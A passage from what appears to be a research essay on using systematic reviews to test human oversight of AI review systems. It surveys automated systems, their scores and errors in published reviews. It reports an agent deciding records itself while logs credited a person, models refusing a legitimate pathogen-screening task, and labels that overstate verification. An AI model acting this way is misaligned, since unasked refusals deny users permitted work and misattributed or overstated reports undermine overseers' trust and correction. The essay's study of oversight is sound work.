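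That is a large gap, but several things exaggerate it. The reference standard was the experts' own final list, so the experts scored 100% by definition. They had also written the original review and read the full texts before settling the list, while the students saw only abstracts. The students got a double movie ticket and a certificate however well they did, and most spent under 20 seconds on each record. In one case, 80% of them rejected a trial whose abstract showed that it might well be eligible. That sounds more like haste than ignorance. Careless overseers are a poor model of overseers who can't understand the work, because higher pay might fix carelessness.

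A newer trial separates some of these causes. *Training and Experience in Study Selection (TESS)* (Ahern, Adedeji and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 12 students with no experience of reviews screen 219 records on treatments for depression. Half receive training for the task, and the other half get minimal guidance. Each student also has a screening partner with either minimal or moderate experience. The researchers compare the students' decisions with those of two experts, who average 9.5 years of experience and settled their differences by discussion.

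So far the team has published only the protocol, and with three students in each condition, the pilot is meant to test the method, not to measure the gap. Before discussing their differences, the two experts agreed on 93% of the records, a kappa of 0.77 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). To calculate how many records they needed, the researchers assumed that the least supported students would reach a kappa of 0.51 against the expert standard and the best supported 0.71. If those guesses are about right, a little training and a good partner could close much of the gap between students and experts. The remaining gap would be larger than the difference between 0.71 and 0.77, however, because each expert would agree more closely with a standard they had helped to set than with the other expert.

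Evidence that experience helps at other stages is mixed. Ahern and colleagues cite research in which experience didn't reliably improve data extraction, and other research in which students' risk-of-bias ratings became more consistent after they practised on ten trials with an experienced reviewer. Experimenters should therefore measure the skill gap at each stage in a pilot and fix the amount of training in advance, since students who learn on the job may become experts during the experiment.

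TESS could also become a small sandwiching experiment with one change. Students decide on each record themselves, and the software shows them where they disagree with "Reviewer 1", whose decisions the researchers loaded beforehand. If those decisions came from an AI system with known errors, the experiment would measure how often students keep a correct judgement when the system's decision is different.

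### When the system is better than the experts

Sandwiching assumes that experts are better than the system, which may no longer be true in systematic reviewing. The automated system otto-SR has outscored a human baseline at screening and data extraction. When experts score a system that is better than they are, they will mark some correct answers as errors and may miss real ones.

The top level doesn't need people with rare talent, though. In the QuALITY experiment, the "experts" were ordinary readers who had time to finish the story. Similarly, a review experiment could give the overseers four hours and give a panel of experienced reviewers several weeks, all the full texts and permission to write to the trials' authors. The panel would then rule on each disputed item. It should be more accurate than its members are in their normal work. It could still defer to a convincing system, so its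 members should judge each item themselves before they learn which answer the system gave.

For some reviews, individual patient data, the original records of every person in a trial, are a better source of answers than any panel. If many patients on the migraine drug dropped out, these records show how many headaches they were having before they left, so a statistician can estimate how much the dropouts affected the result. The system and the overseers would see only the published reports, and their conclusions would be checked against the records. This works only for trials whose investigators share their data, and those trials may be better run than the rest. It also can't show whether the search missed a trial.

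Planted errors stay usable no matter how good the system becomes, because the experimenters know where they put them. But people can only plant the kinds of errors they can think of, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones.

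## Automated review systems from 2024 to 2026

An oversight experiment on a whole review needs an AI system that can do the review and record each step. Many review systems were available by late 2026. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, compare their own system with 15 others, but few of them go from a question to a conclusion. Many start with records a person has already found or papers a person has already chosen, and several stop before the meta-analysis. The starting point matters to an overseer because a trial that the system's search missed won't appear anywhere in its records.

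### From a question to a pooled estimate

Suppose someone types the migraine question into a system that automates the whole review. A language model turns the question into a protocol with eligibility criteria and writes the search queries, which ordinary software sends to the databases. The model then reads the criteria with the title and abstract of one record at a time, and returns a decision and a reason. Software downloads the full text of each remaining record. The model checks the text against the criteria and copies out the numbers. A statistics package pools them, and the model drafts the report.

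The table combines features of several systems, and few have all of them.

| Human stage | What replaces it | What it passes on | Where a person can step in | What an overseer can read later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | A model call | Eligibility criteria | Editing and confirming the criteria | Each confirmed version |
| Search | A model writes queries, code runs them | A list of records | Editing the queries | Exact queries and counts |
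| Screening | One model call per record | The records it didn't reject | Deciding borderline records, reversing decisions | A decision and reason for every record |
| Getting full texts | Code | PDFs | Adding missing papers by hand | A list of papers it couldn't download |
| Data extraction | One or more model calls per paper | A table of values | Correcting values | Each value with a quotation and page |
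| Risk of bias | Model calls for each trial | Ratings | Changing ratings | An explanation for each rating |
| Pooling | Statistical software | The pooled estimate and forest plot | Choosing fixed or random effects | The code and its inputs |
| Writing | A model call | A draft | Approving the outline | Earlier drafts |

The system gives a reason for every record it rejects, which is more than Cochrane asks for. Anyone can also rerun the statistical code and get the same answer. Cruz and colleagues note that people can't reproduce the model's decisions this way and have to rely on the files it saves.

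In PARIS, a "conductor" agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, assigns work to 15 specialized agents. They communicate only through files in a shared folder, and the conductor checks that each expected file exists before starting the next step. One agent scores every record from 0 to 10 and accepts those scoring at least 4. A person decides the borderline cases, judges whether the collection of papers is adequate, and approves the outline. PARIS maps the themes of a field but doesn't rate risk of bias or pool results.

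Cruz and colleagues audited two complete runs and published what went wrong. In a review of chatbots in universities, the researcher responsible for the borderline papers told the conductor to decide on them itself. The conductor wrote its own inclusion rule and decided all 72, going against the screening agent's recommendation in 15 cases. The files recorded that the conductor had made these decisions, but the software treated them as a person's.

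The other run, on AI methods for systematic reviews, had worse problems. The search agent captured only the first five or six records from most of its main queries. It saved one-sentence paraphrases in place of the abstracts, and the later agents worked from these paraphrases. Four files gave four different numbers of accepted or included papers: 114, 117, 123 and 125. An AI reviewer from the same model family missed this. Cruz and colleagues found these errors by comparing the files with each other, which an overseer who only read the final manuscript couldn't have done. They haven't yet compared PARIS's reviews with human ones.

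In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) did make such a comparison, using a system that also computes the pooled estimate. They asked it whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than messages written by people. It retrieved only 28 records, which a person could have screened in an hour, and pooled 20 results from eight studies. The eight included five of the seven studies in a published meta-analysis. The system missed one of the other two because its search didn't find it, and the second because it couldn't download it.

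AutoSynthesis estimated an effect of 0.143 standard deviations in favour of the language models, compared with 0.020 in the published analysis. Taherinezhad and colleagues consider these similar because they differ by less than 0.20. This tolerance is generous for such a small effect, since any result from −0.18 to 0.22 would have passed. A reader would probably draw different conclusions from the two estimates, because the published one is close to zero, while the system's 95% confidence interval, from 0.059 to 0.226, excludes both zero and the published figure. Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the search, but even for the studies used in both analyses, the effect sizes correlated at only 0.69.

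Search seems to be a weakness in larger tests too. *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark of meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals, includes end-to-end tests on 86 of them. One system that used keyword search had a screening accuracy of 96%, but its final lists contained only 45% of the studies they should have included.

*meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a more complete system. Its ten stages run from the search to a finished manuscript, and it stops at five points until a person makes a decision. It also drafts the certainty ratings and checks for 12 kinds of overclaiming. Lin and Yeh present the design but don't test whether the reviews are right. For a similar system, LUMEN, the results matched published meta-analyses on the direction of 13 outcomes.

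### otto-SR

The best-known comparison with human reviewers involves otto-SR, which starts from the results of a human search, uploaded by the user. According to its project page, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the PDFs to structured text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens abstracts and full texts, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data. All three models were several generations old by late 2026.

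In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao, Arora and colleagues tested the system in four phases. The first three each tested one stage of the review process, and in the fourth they used the system to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews. Specificity, in the first row, is the share of ineligible records that a process rejects.

| Stage | Material | Reference standard | otto-SR | Human researchers |
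|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | The original reviews' decisions after full-text screening | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
| Data extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | The original data after blinded adjudication | Accuracy 93.1% | Accuracy 79.7% |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | The original ratings after blinded adjudication | Agreement 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74 on three tools | No comparison |

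Out of 100 eligible studies, otto-SR would miss about three and the human researchers about 18. Its specificity was almost the same as theirs, so it didn't find more eligible studies by keeping everything. But the human figure depends heavily on who does the screening and how cautious they are. The people in this test were graduate-level researchers, not the original review teams. Elicit puts the sensitivity of two human reviewers screening abstracts at 98% and their specificity at 69%. Those reviewers kept nearly a third of the ineligible records, which is reasonable when someone will read the full text later. Otto-SR may not have as large a lead over a careful professional team.

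The results on risk of bias are harder to interpret. Otto-SR's agreement with the adjudicated ratings was 0.98 on RoB 2, 0.95 on the Newcastle-Ottawa scale for observational studies, and 0.74 on QUADAS-2 for studies of diagnostic tests. These figures are Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses. AC2 can stay high when most studies get the same rating, so the figures aren't comparable with kappas. Even so, 0.98 is surprising for a task on which Cochrane's own teams often disagree. Adjudication may have removed some of the original reviewers' idiosyncrasies from the reference standard. Without a human score against the same standard, nobody can tell whether otto-SR is better than an experienced reviewer or whether the adjudicated ratings were easy to match.

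Cao and colleagues have also changed how they describe the system. In the first version of the abstract, from June 2025, they wrote that language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance", and described an "end-to-end" workflow "from initial search to analysis". In the revised abstract, they kept the same figures for screening and extraction but dropped the words "autonomously" and "superhuman", and described a workflow for three labour-intensive tasks.

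More importantly, the revised abstract reports that two people reviewed all discrepancies before otto-SR's output was used in the new meta-analyses. The first version mentioned no human checking and said the system had reproduced 12 reviews in two days. The revision drops the two-day figure and doesn't give the hours people spent checking. This doesn't affect the screening and extraction scores, but it means the updated conclusions in the final phase came from an AI system and human reviewers working together.

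Cao's abstract for a health economics conference in May 2026 again uses the stronger wording, "superhuman performance", and leaves out the human review. Outsiders can't easily test the claim because, according to the UBC Wiki, the team hadn't publicly released otto-SR as of 2026.

### Systems that cover part of the process

TrialMind, a 2025 system for clinical reviews, covers searching, screening and data extraction. Its developers tested it on 100 published reviews containing 2,220 studies. Cruz and colleagues report that its searches found 71% to 83% of the studies, compared with 14% to 23% for searches written by people. The figures for human-written searches can't represent professional searching, though, because human review teams had found those 2,220 studies.

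Later tests examine individual stages more closely. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, Padarha, Kearns and colleagues (2026) built a system called AgentSLR and compared its output with expert labels for 16,248 articles on dangerous pathogens such as Ebola and Zika. They ran it with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused the task, perhaps because of the subject.

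Padarha and colleagues mainly used F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and equals 1 for a perfect result. The best models scored 0.77 on abstracts and 0.87 on full texts, but none averaged more than 0.67 on data extraction. One paper may report several infection rates for different places and age groups, so a system has to find every rate and match it to the right population. Recognizing that a paper contained relevant data was easier, with average scores of 0.72 to 0.80. They concluded that the models weren't reliable enough to use unsupervised.

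*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer system on part of the same collection. The system does its own search, continues through data extraction, and then sorts the studies into categories without pooling their results. The user sets the criteria in conversation, and an agent writes guidance on borderline cases for the user to edit and confirm. The model then places each record on a five-level scale from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include", giving the deciding rule and a quotation from the title or abstract. The system rejects only records at the two lowest levels. If it can't find the quotation in the record, it flags the exclusion for a person, but the record stays excluded unless the person steps in.

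ReviewPilot labels an extracted value "verified" if the quotation given for it appears in the paper. Suppose a report on the migraine drug contains the sentence "48 patients withdrew", and the system records 48 withdrawals in the drug group. The value is still labelled "verified" even if the 48 includes patients on placebo. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to judge whether the quotation supports the value, but a hurried overseer who sees the label could easily assume that someone already has.

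They tested screening on 5,614 records, of which experts had included 854. ReviewPilot beat both AgentSLR and a single simple prompt on all three models they tried, with an F1 of up to 0.776, averaged over included and excluded records. They don't report sensitivity, which matters more to reviewers, but it follows from the other figures:

| Sensitivity | ReviewPilot | AgentSLR | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
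| gpt-6-luna | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91% | 96% | 97% |

By this measure, ReviewPilot comes last every time. It scores well on F1 because it sends only 26% to 29% of records to full-text review, compared with 33% to 42% for AgentSLR. However, ReviewPilot also rejects more of the eligible papers. It does best on data extraction with all three models, scoring up to 0.788 on five fields from 178 papers.

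In two larger demonstrations, researchers reinstated three excluded records out of 2,241 in one review and four out of 3,000 in the other. They checked only flagged and sampled decisions, so the rest may include other errors.

*AUTOFOREST* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) leaves searching and screening to people. The user uploads the papers, and the system suggests which treatments and outcomes to compare, extracts the numbers, rates risk of bias and draws the forest plot. At each step the user can read the model's explanation and correct the result. Pronesti and colleagues tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 32 forest plots from 18 Cochrane reviews. Four clinical experts and four graduate students did the work by hand and with the system's help.

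| | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction accuracy by hand | 36.9% | 45.8% |
| Extraction accuracy, system alone | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Extraction accuracy, system plus corrections | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| Risk-of-bias accuracy by hand | 40.0% | 69.4% |
| Risk-of-bias accuracy, system alone | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| Risk-of-bias accuracy, system plus corrections | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| Minutes per plot by hand | 53.8 | 70.4 |
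| Minutes per plot with the system | 26.5 | 29.8 |

The human researchers in the otto-SR study extracted only about 80% of the data correctly by hand, which is suspiciously low. Either they rushed or the scoring was unusually strict. The risk-of-bias results are more interesting for oversight. Experts raised the system's accuracy by 15.5 points and students by only 2.6, although students reported changing slightly more of the ratings (14.3%, against 12.5% for experts). These percentages must have a different denominator from the accuracy figures, because changing 12.5% of the ratings can't raise accuracy by 15.5 points. With only four people in each group, the results are weak evidence that experts can correct an AI system at the risk-of-bias stage but novices struggle to.

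Elicit sells the most widely available of these systems. In May 2026 it announced a version that runs both keyword searches, which others can repeat exactly, and an AI search that matches papers by meaning. The AI can act as second reviewer to one person or assist two human reviewers. Elicit records a reason and supporting quotations for each screening decision and links every extracted value to the passage, table or figure it came from.

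In Elicit's own tests, one AI search finds 95% of the studies included in 888 Cochrane reviews, and screening has a sensitivity of 97% on abstracts and 99.5% on full texts. Elicit also reports 96% accuracy for extracting methods, participants and interventions, but that figure doesn't cover the trial results, which a meta-analysis pools. On its home page, Elicit describes the product as automating screening and extraction and "partially supporting search and report generation".

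| System | Starts from | Ends with | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSynthesis | A question | A pooled estimate and report | A published meta-analysis |
| meta-pipe | A question | A pooled estimate and manuscript | Nothing yet |
| PARIS | A question | A manuscript without pooling | Nothing yet |
| ReviewPilot | A question and criteria | Extracted data in categories | Expert labels |
| Elicit | A question | Extracted data and a report | Cochrane reviews and human reviewers |
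| TrialMind | A question | Extracted data | Published reviews |
| otto-SR | Results of a human search | Data for a meta-analysis | Published reviews and human researchers |
| AutoForest | Papers chosen by a person | A forest plot | Cochrane reviews and eight participants |

### How far to trust the scores

*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, one of the largest evaluations, reaches a cautious conclusion. In a two-year blinded programme, Kharawala, Jindal and colleagues at Bridge Medical Consulting, a London consultancy, compared AI systems with completed human reviews on 20,594 abstracts, 2,066 full texts and 51,352 data points.

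On abstracts, the systems kept 89% to 98% of the studies that ended up in the finished reviews. On full texts, they kept at least 99%, but their specificity was only 6% to 22%. The team had tuned them to avoid missing eligible studies, so they also kept at least 78 of every 100 ineligible papers and saved people little reading.

Data extraction went better. When a system gave a value, it matched the human one 98% to 100% of the time. But the systems left out between 2% and 15% of the data, with more omissions in studies that had several subgroups, dense data or non-significant findings. Omitting non-significant findings could bias a review, because the pooled estimate would make the treatment look better than it is. An overseer could check every number in the table without noticing that these results were missing.

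Kharawala and colleagues call AI "a very strong augmentation tool for expert humans" but "not yet" an independent agent. Their models ranged from GPT-4 in 2023 to o3-mini in 2025, so this conclusion may be out of date. Newer evidence doesn't settle the question. PARIS ran on Claude Opus 5.5 in one of its two trials, and ReviewPilot used gpt-6-luna, but no one has tested either system as thoroughly as Kharawala's and Cao's teams tested much older models.

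Many studies in this field also leave out information that readers need to judge them. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies, published up to December 2025, that tested language models on 440 review tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for completeness of reporting was 0.52. It was 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about the study's protocol. The researchers who ran these studies claimed that the model outperformed the comparator in about 65% of the tasks. They claimed it was ready for practical use in almost half, nearly always with qualifications.

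For all but one of the 440 tasks, the researchers didn't report locking the test set before improving their prompts. Choosing prompts by their test scores can inflate the results. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 100 eligible records, and each prompt has a true sensitivity of 90%. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will typically score about 95%. A team that reports only this prompt will overstate its sensitivity by about five points, even without any dishonesty. In practice, the effect is usually smaller because similar prompts make overlapping errors, but a reader can't estimate it without knowing how many prompts the team tried.

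A team may have used a safeguard without reporting it, and Lai and colleagues rated about 61% of their assessments as having a low risk of bias. Their criticism comes partly from inside the field, since Cao is a co-author. Xue and colleagues do disclose that they refined ReviewPilot's screening instructions using scores from the same records on which they later tested it, though this reuse weakens their result.

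## Errors in published reviews used as the reference standard

The first premise of the case for reviews as a testbed is that published reviews are accurate enough to score against. The most direct test is to redo some of them.

### Ten reviews done again

Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, repeated much of the work behind ten reviews of health treatments, on subjects from vitamin D to surgery for oesophageal cancer. The study was the last in REPRISE, a project on whether other researchers can reproduce systematic reviews. Of 300 reviews published in November 2020, only these ten reported their full search strategies, the number of records from each search and the data from each study, and also had at most ten studies in their first meta-analysis. The reporting requirements mean that the ten are better documented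 than most reviews.

Two information specialists, each with over 25 years' experience, reran the searches. Two experienced reviewers judged the full texts, extracted the data and calculated the first meta-analysis in each review. At first none of the four could see the original results. The team then revealed them and looked for the cause of each difference.

The searches had the worst results. The specialists could rerun 45 of the 46, and the original reviewers had reported a record count for 43. One specialist's count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 of those 43 searches (58%), and the other's in 21 (49%). The two specialists' counts also differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of the 45 searches. They suspected that the differences came from syntax errors, unreported limits and different default settings on the websites that host each database.

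Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, had found much the same in a larger sample of 453 searches from 100 reviews. They could compare record counts for only 88 of these searches. In 47 the counts were within 10% of each other, and in the other 41 they differed by more, including six that were off by more than 1,000%. Only one review reported all the necessary details and had every search come out within 10%. (Hamilton and colleagues, though specialists, miscopied this study's result as 41 matching searches out of 88.) Even an exact copy of a search may not return the same number of records. Pieper, Heß and Faggion (2021), in *A new method for testing reproducibility in systematic reviews was developed*, pasted one review's complete strategy into Cochrane's register of trials, got 692 records instead of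 721, and couldn't explain the difference.

This is weaker evidence against the reviews than it seems, because both larger studies compared only the number of records. A search can return hundreds of extra records without finding another eligible trial.

Agreement on eligibility was much better. The two reviewers who repeated the full-text screening disagreed with the original teams on 13 of 185 articles (kappa 0.82). Hamilton and colleagues traced four of these disagreements to incomplete or wrong criteria that their own coordinator had passed on, four to ambiguous criteria in the published reviews, and three to mistakes by the two reviewers. The other two remained unexplained. After seeing the original decisions, the reviewers changed ten of their own and still disagreed about three. They may have made some of these changes in deference to the published answer, but in many cases they had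 also been missing information.

Both sides extracted data from 40 reports, with 27 discrepancies:

| Cause | Discrepancies |
|---|---|
| Trivial differences between statistical programs | 9 |
| Reading numbers off a graph | 7 |
| Unclear rules about which result to use | 7 |
| Mistakes by the original reviewers | 3 |
| Unknown | 1 |

In eight of the ten meta-analyses, the new pooled estimate or the width of its confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%. Five still differed by that much after the team had resolved what it could. Hamilton and colleagues called a difference meaningful if the effect's direction or statistical significance changed. One meta-analysis had a meaningful difference at first and none did at the end. The initial difference arose because the coordinator hadn't told the reviewers about a limit on follow-up time.

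A pooled result can change little when one of its inputs is wrong. In the migraine example, the correct estimate is −1.29 headache days a month. Entering Trial C's result as −1.0 instead of −3.0 changes the estimate to −1.19, a difference of 7%. If the standard error stayed the same, the estimate would have to shrink by two thirds, to about −0.43, to lose statistical significance. Several small mistakes in different directions would also partly cancel out.

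Hamilton found no meaningful differences in ten reviews, but with a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as 28%. The reviewers who repeated the screening also received only articles that the original teams had already found and examined, so they couldn't discover a missed trial. Two of the ten results were fragile for reasons unrelated to mistakes. One lost significance when the team left out data estimated from survival curves, and the other changed direction when the team added a study whose averages it had to estimate.

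### Reviews in which corrections changed the result

Ford, Guyatt and colleagues (2010), in *Errors in the conduct of systematic reviews of pharmacological interventions*, found far more serious problems in eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Unlike Hamilton's team, they looked for trials the reviewers should have found. Six reviews had missed a total of 17 different eligible trials. In five reviews, between 13% and 29% of the included trials failed the reviewers' own criteria. All eight contained extraction errors, and 15 of the 16 pooled effects were wrong. Corrections changed five effects by at least 10% and changed whether another four were statistically significant. These reviews cover one condition and date from 2008 or earlier, and the corrections, also made by people, could contain errors too, but a quarter of effects gaining or losing significance is a high rate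 for a reference standard.

Reviews of side effects fall in between. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked 201 such reviews against the original trial reports, trial registries and drug companies' websites. They couldn't reproduce the data for 1,762 of 10,386 trials (17%). Two thirds of the meta-analyses and 85% of the reviews had at least one such problem.

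| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 49.2% | Reviewers recorded 482 patients with heart failure instead of 68; 482 had stopped treatment because of toxicity |
| Ambiguous | 29.9% | Reviewers recorded 9 and 17 cases of heart failure from a trial that reported only a total for all cardiac events |
| Zero assumption | 12.5% | Reviewers recorded no severe infections because the trial didn't mention any |
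| Misidentification | 6.5% | Reviewers counted one trial twice because it had two publications |
| Mismatching | 1.9% | Reviewers swapped the sizes of the two groups, 53 and 55 |

The 17% overstates how often reviewers were wrong. Xu and colleagues classed an entry as ambiguous when they couldn't tell where it came from, so some of those entries may be correct. Zero assumptions may also be correct, since they are guesses. The other three types are clear mistakes and affected 1,015 trials, or about 10%. Hamilton's team found a close rate, with three reviewer mistakes in 40 reports.

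Cochrane's rule that two people work independently doesn't seem to have prevented these errors. 83% of the reviews reported using two extractors, and reviews with a second extractor or checker had about the same odds of containing an error as the rest (odds ratio 0.9). But the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 2.5, so a large benefit is possible, and some reviewers who reported double extraction may not have done it carefully.

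Xu and colleagues then corrected the 288 meta-analyses whose errors were all unambiguous. The effect changed by at least 20% in 37 of these, changed direction in ten, and gained or lost significance in 19. In one case, a significant odds ratio of 3.82, which suggested much higher odds of harm, fell to 0.93. If the 275 error-free meta-analyses are included, the share that gained or lost significance drops from 6.6% to 3.4%. This share can't be calculated for the other 266 meta-analyses, because their ambiguous entries have no known correct value.

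### What makes an error matter

The three studies used different methods, so the comparison below is rough.

| | Hamilton and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Ford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 10, on various treatments | 201, on adverse events | 8, on irritable bowel syndrome |
| Changed in size | 5 of 10, by more than 10% | 37 of 288, by at least 20% | 5 of 16, by at least 10% |
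| Changed in significance | 0 of 10 | 19 of 288 | 4 of 16 |

Rare events explain some of the differences. Xu and colleagues give the example of a 100-patient trial in which two people die in the treatment group and one in the control group. If a reviewer counts one death too few in the treatment group, the relative risk drops from 2 to 1 and the apparent harm disappears. With 30 and 15 deaths, the same error would change the relative risk only from 2 to 1.93.

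An error also matters more if it affects a heavily weighted trial. Suppose someone drops a minus sign in the migraine review. If the error is in Trial C, which has 1 of the 21 units of weight, the pooled estimate changes from −1.29 to −1.00. If it is in Trial B, which has 16 units, the estimate becomes +0.24, so the drug appears to cause headaches.

The same mistake matters more when the result is close to a threshold. If the pooled estimate had been −0.45 with the same standard error, a 10% error could have made it non-significant. This is partly a weakness of significance as a measure, since the evidence would hardly have changed, but readers and guideline panels often treat significant and non-significant results differently.

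Errors in the same direction add up. In Xu's corrected meta-analyses, 151 effects became smaller and 137 larger, so on average the errors nearly balanced, but they may not within a single review. A reviewer who enters zero whenever a trial report doesn't mention a side effect will usually pull the result toward no difference, repeating the error for every such trial.

### Why a correct system may disagree with a review

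A system and a published review can disagree because the review team made a mistake, because the question has more than one defensible answer, or because the system has newer evidence. Errors in the trials themselves do not cause disagreements.

Human mistakes are easiest to see when two groups screen the same records. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared a single reviewer with a team of four trained assistants on 1,131 records about the social meaning of gaze. The reviewer and the team each kept about 83% of the 316 records that later proved eligible. Both kept 212 of these, only the reviewer kept another 50, and only the team kept another 48. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed about 11 eligible records (50 × 48 ÷ 212). The true number is probably higher,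 because vague abstracts tend to mislead everyone.

AI systems had caught six of these records. But the researchers read the full text of a record only if a person or one of two early AI runs had selected it, so a study that they all rejected can't appear in the reference standard. A later AI run selected 13 of the 209 records that had been rejected by everyone and by both early runs. When the researchers looked at those 13 again, they thought two should be read in full.

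Other disagreements come from methods that the reviewers didn't fully report. A trial may give results both for all patients and for those who finished treatment, and unless the protocol specifies which to use, either is defensible. The people repeating the vitamin D review had to ask what counted as a low dose. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026), one model classified a study at Volvo Trucks as outside the software industry, while the researcher included any company that develops software.

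Mäntylä and colleagues sorted 108 disagreements between people and models in six software engineering reviews by cause. They attributed five to human error, including a study that both reviewers had overlooked, and about 30% to unclear terms or abstracts with too little information. They attributed most of the rest to the models. The researchers were judging their own earlier decisions, so they may have undercounted human errors.

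Some disagreements arise only because the system and the review team searched on different dates. A system that searches today will find trials published after the team stopped looking. An evaluator should set the system's search to the same cutoff, but often can't do so exactly. In the sample Rethlefsen and colleagues studied, reviewers gave an exact date for only 23% of the searches. Databases also add some papers late, so a trial published before the cutoff may not have been there when the original team searched.

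Faults in the trials themselves don't show up as disagreements between the system and the published review. Suppose the report of Trial B misprints its main result. The review team and the system both copy the number accurately, so the system is scored as correct, but the pooled estimate is wrong. Poor trial reports also cause some of the errors in reviews. Xu and colleagues think many extraction errors happen because trials define side effects vaguely. A published review can therefore help test whether an overseer correctly judged how the system used the published evidence, but it can't establish whether the drug works.

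Evaluators should correct the reference standard where it contains mistakes, accept every defensible answer where the methods were unclear, and remove later studies from the comparison. They need a procedure for settling disputes about which of these cases applies. For faults in the trials, they need evidence from outside the published reports.

### How a flawed reference changes the score

Suppose 50 studies are eligible for a review. The human team finds 40 of them and wrongly includes two others, so the published list has 42. An AI system finds 49 of the 50, missing one that the team found. It therefore shares 39 studies with the published list and has ten that the team missed.

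Measured against the published review, the system has a sensitivity of 39/42 (93%) and a precision of 39/49 (80%). Two of its three apparent misses are ineligible studies that it correctly rejected, and all ten of its apparent false positives are eligible studies that the review left out. Its true sensitivity is therefore 49/50 (98%), and its true precision is 49/49 (100%).

| | Scored sensitivity | Scored precision | True sensitivity | True precision |
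|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system above | 93% | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| A perfect system | 95% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| An exact copy of the review | 100% | 100% | 80% | 95% |

When scored against the review, the perfect system's sensitivity equals the review's true precision (40/42), and its precision equals the review's true sensitivity (40/50). Studies that the human team missed therefore lower the system's precision, while studies that the team wrongly included lower its sensitivity. An exact copy of the review scores highest although it is the worst of the three, so a system that makes the same mistakes as people will look better than it is.

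The maximum sensitivity a system can reach depends on the review. After all their discussions, Hamilton's team still rejected two of the 48 studies in the original meta-analyses. If they were right, a perfect system would score 96% against those meta-analyses. It would score as little as 71% against the irritable bowel reviews with the most ineligible trials. Otto-SR's reported sensitivity of 96.7% against original screening decisions may already be close to the maximum.

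Researchers who test search engines have long faced the same problem. Soboroff (2024) writes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that "No system can outperform the evaluation's answer key." In an experiment published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues made an answer key by picking documents at random from those the competing systems had retrieved. The best systems then looked like the worst, because the random picks were mostly documents that many systems had found, while the best systems also found ones that the others missed. An AI reviewer that finds obscure trials could be scored too low for the same reason. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) also warns that human labels can't show when a model has become better than people.

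### What a flawed reference can still measure

Low scores remain informative. If a system finds only 25 of the 42 studies on the published list, it has missed 17, and at most two of those were ineligible. Even if it also found all ten studies that the human team missed, its true sensitivity can't exceed 35/50, or 70%. High scores are harder to interpret. Two systems that find 39 and 41 of the 42 score 93% and 98%, but the whole difference could come from the two ineligible studies.

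Soboroff cites a 1998 paper by Ellen Voorhees which found that people disagree about which documents are relevant, but that this doesn't affect the order of search systems in a large evaluation. This is encouraging for comparisons between systems that differ a lot, but the leading systems are harder to separate. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found that when a language model made the relevance judgments, the rankings became less accurate toward the top, and some systems dropped by up to 50 places. Errors in human reviews may have a different pattern, but they are also a reason to distrust small gaps between the best systems.

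Precision is the least trustworthy of the usual scores, since human teams often miss eligible studies. Errors in published reviews also limit scores for extracting side effects. If Xu's sample is typical, a system that made no mistakes would disagree with the reviews on at least 10% of trials. Neither score can support a claim that a system is better than people unless someone first checks the disagreements.

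Oversight experiments are in a better position, because they mostly compare groups of overseers on the same reviews. Suppose overseers judge many items as right or wrong, and the answer key is wrong on a random 5% of them. An overseer whose true accuracy is *a* will score

0.95 × *a* + 0.05 × (1 − *a*).

An overseer with 90% accuracy scores 86%, and one with 80% accuracy scores 77%. The better overseer still scores higher, by nine points instead of ten. This assumes that the errors in the reference standard are unrelated to the overseers' own mistakes. If a method leads overseers to make the same mistakes as the review team, its score will be too high, and it may outscore a better method.

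Published reviews are probably a safer standard for scoring an overseer's verdict on the main conclusion than for scoring individual records, at least for common outcomes and clear effects. In Hamilton's sample, half the meta-analyses differed from the originals by more than 10% in some respect, but none changed direction or significance. For rare side effects or results that barely reach significance, experimenters would have to check the published review before using it as the reference standard.

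## Deciding who is right when AI and human reviews disagree

When an AI system and a published review disagree, either could be wrong. The second premise of the case for using reviews as a testbed is that experts can find out which is wrong.

### Twelve Cochrane reviews repeated with otto-SR
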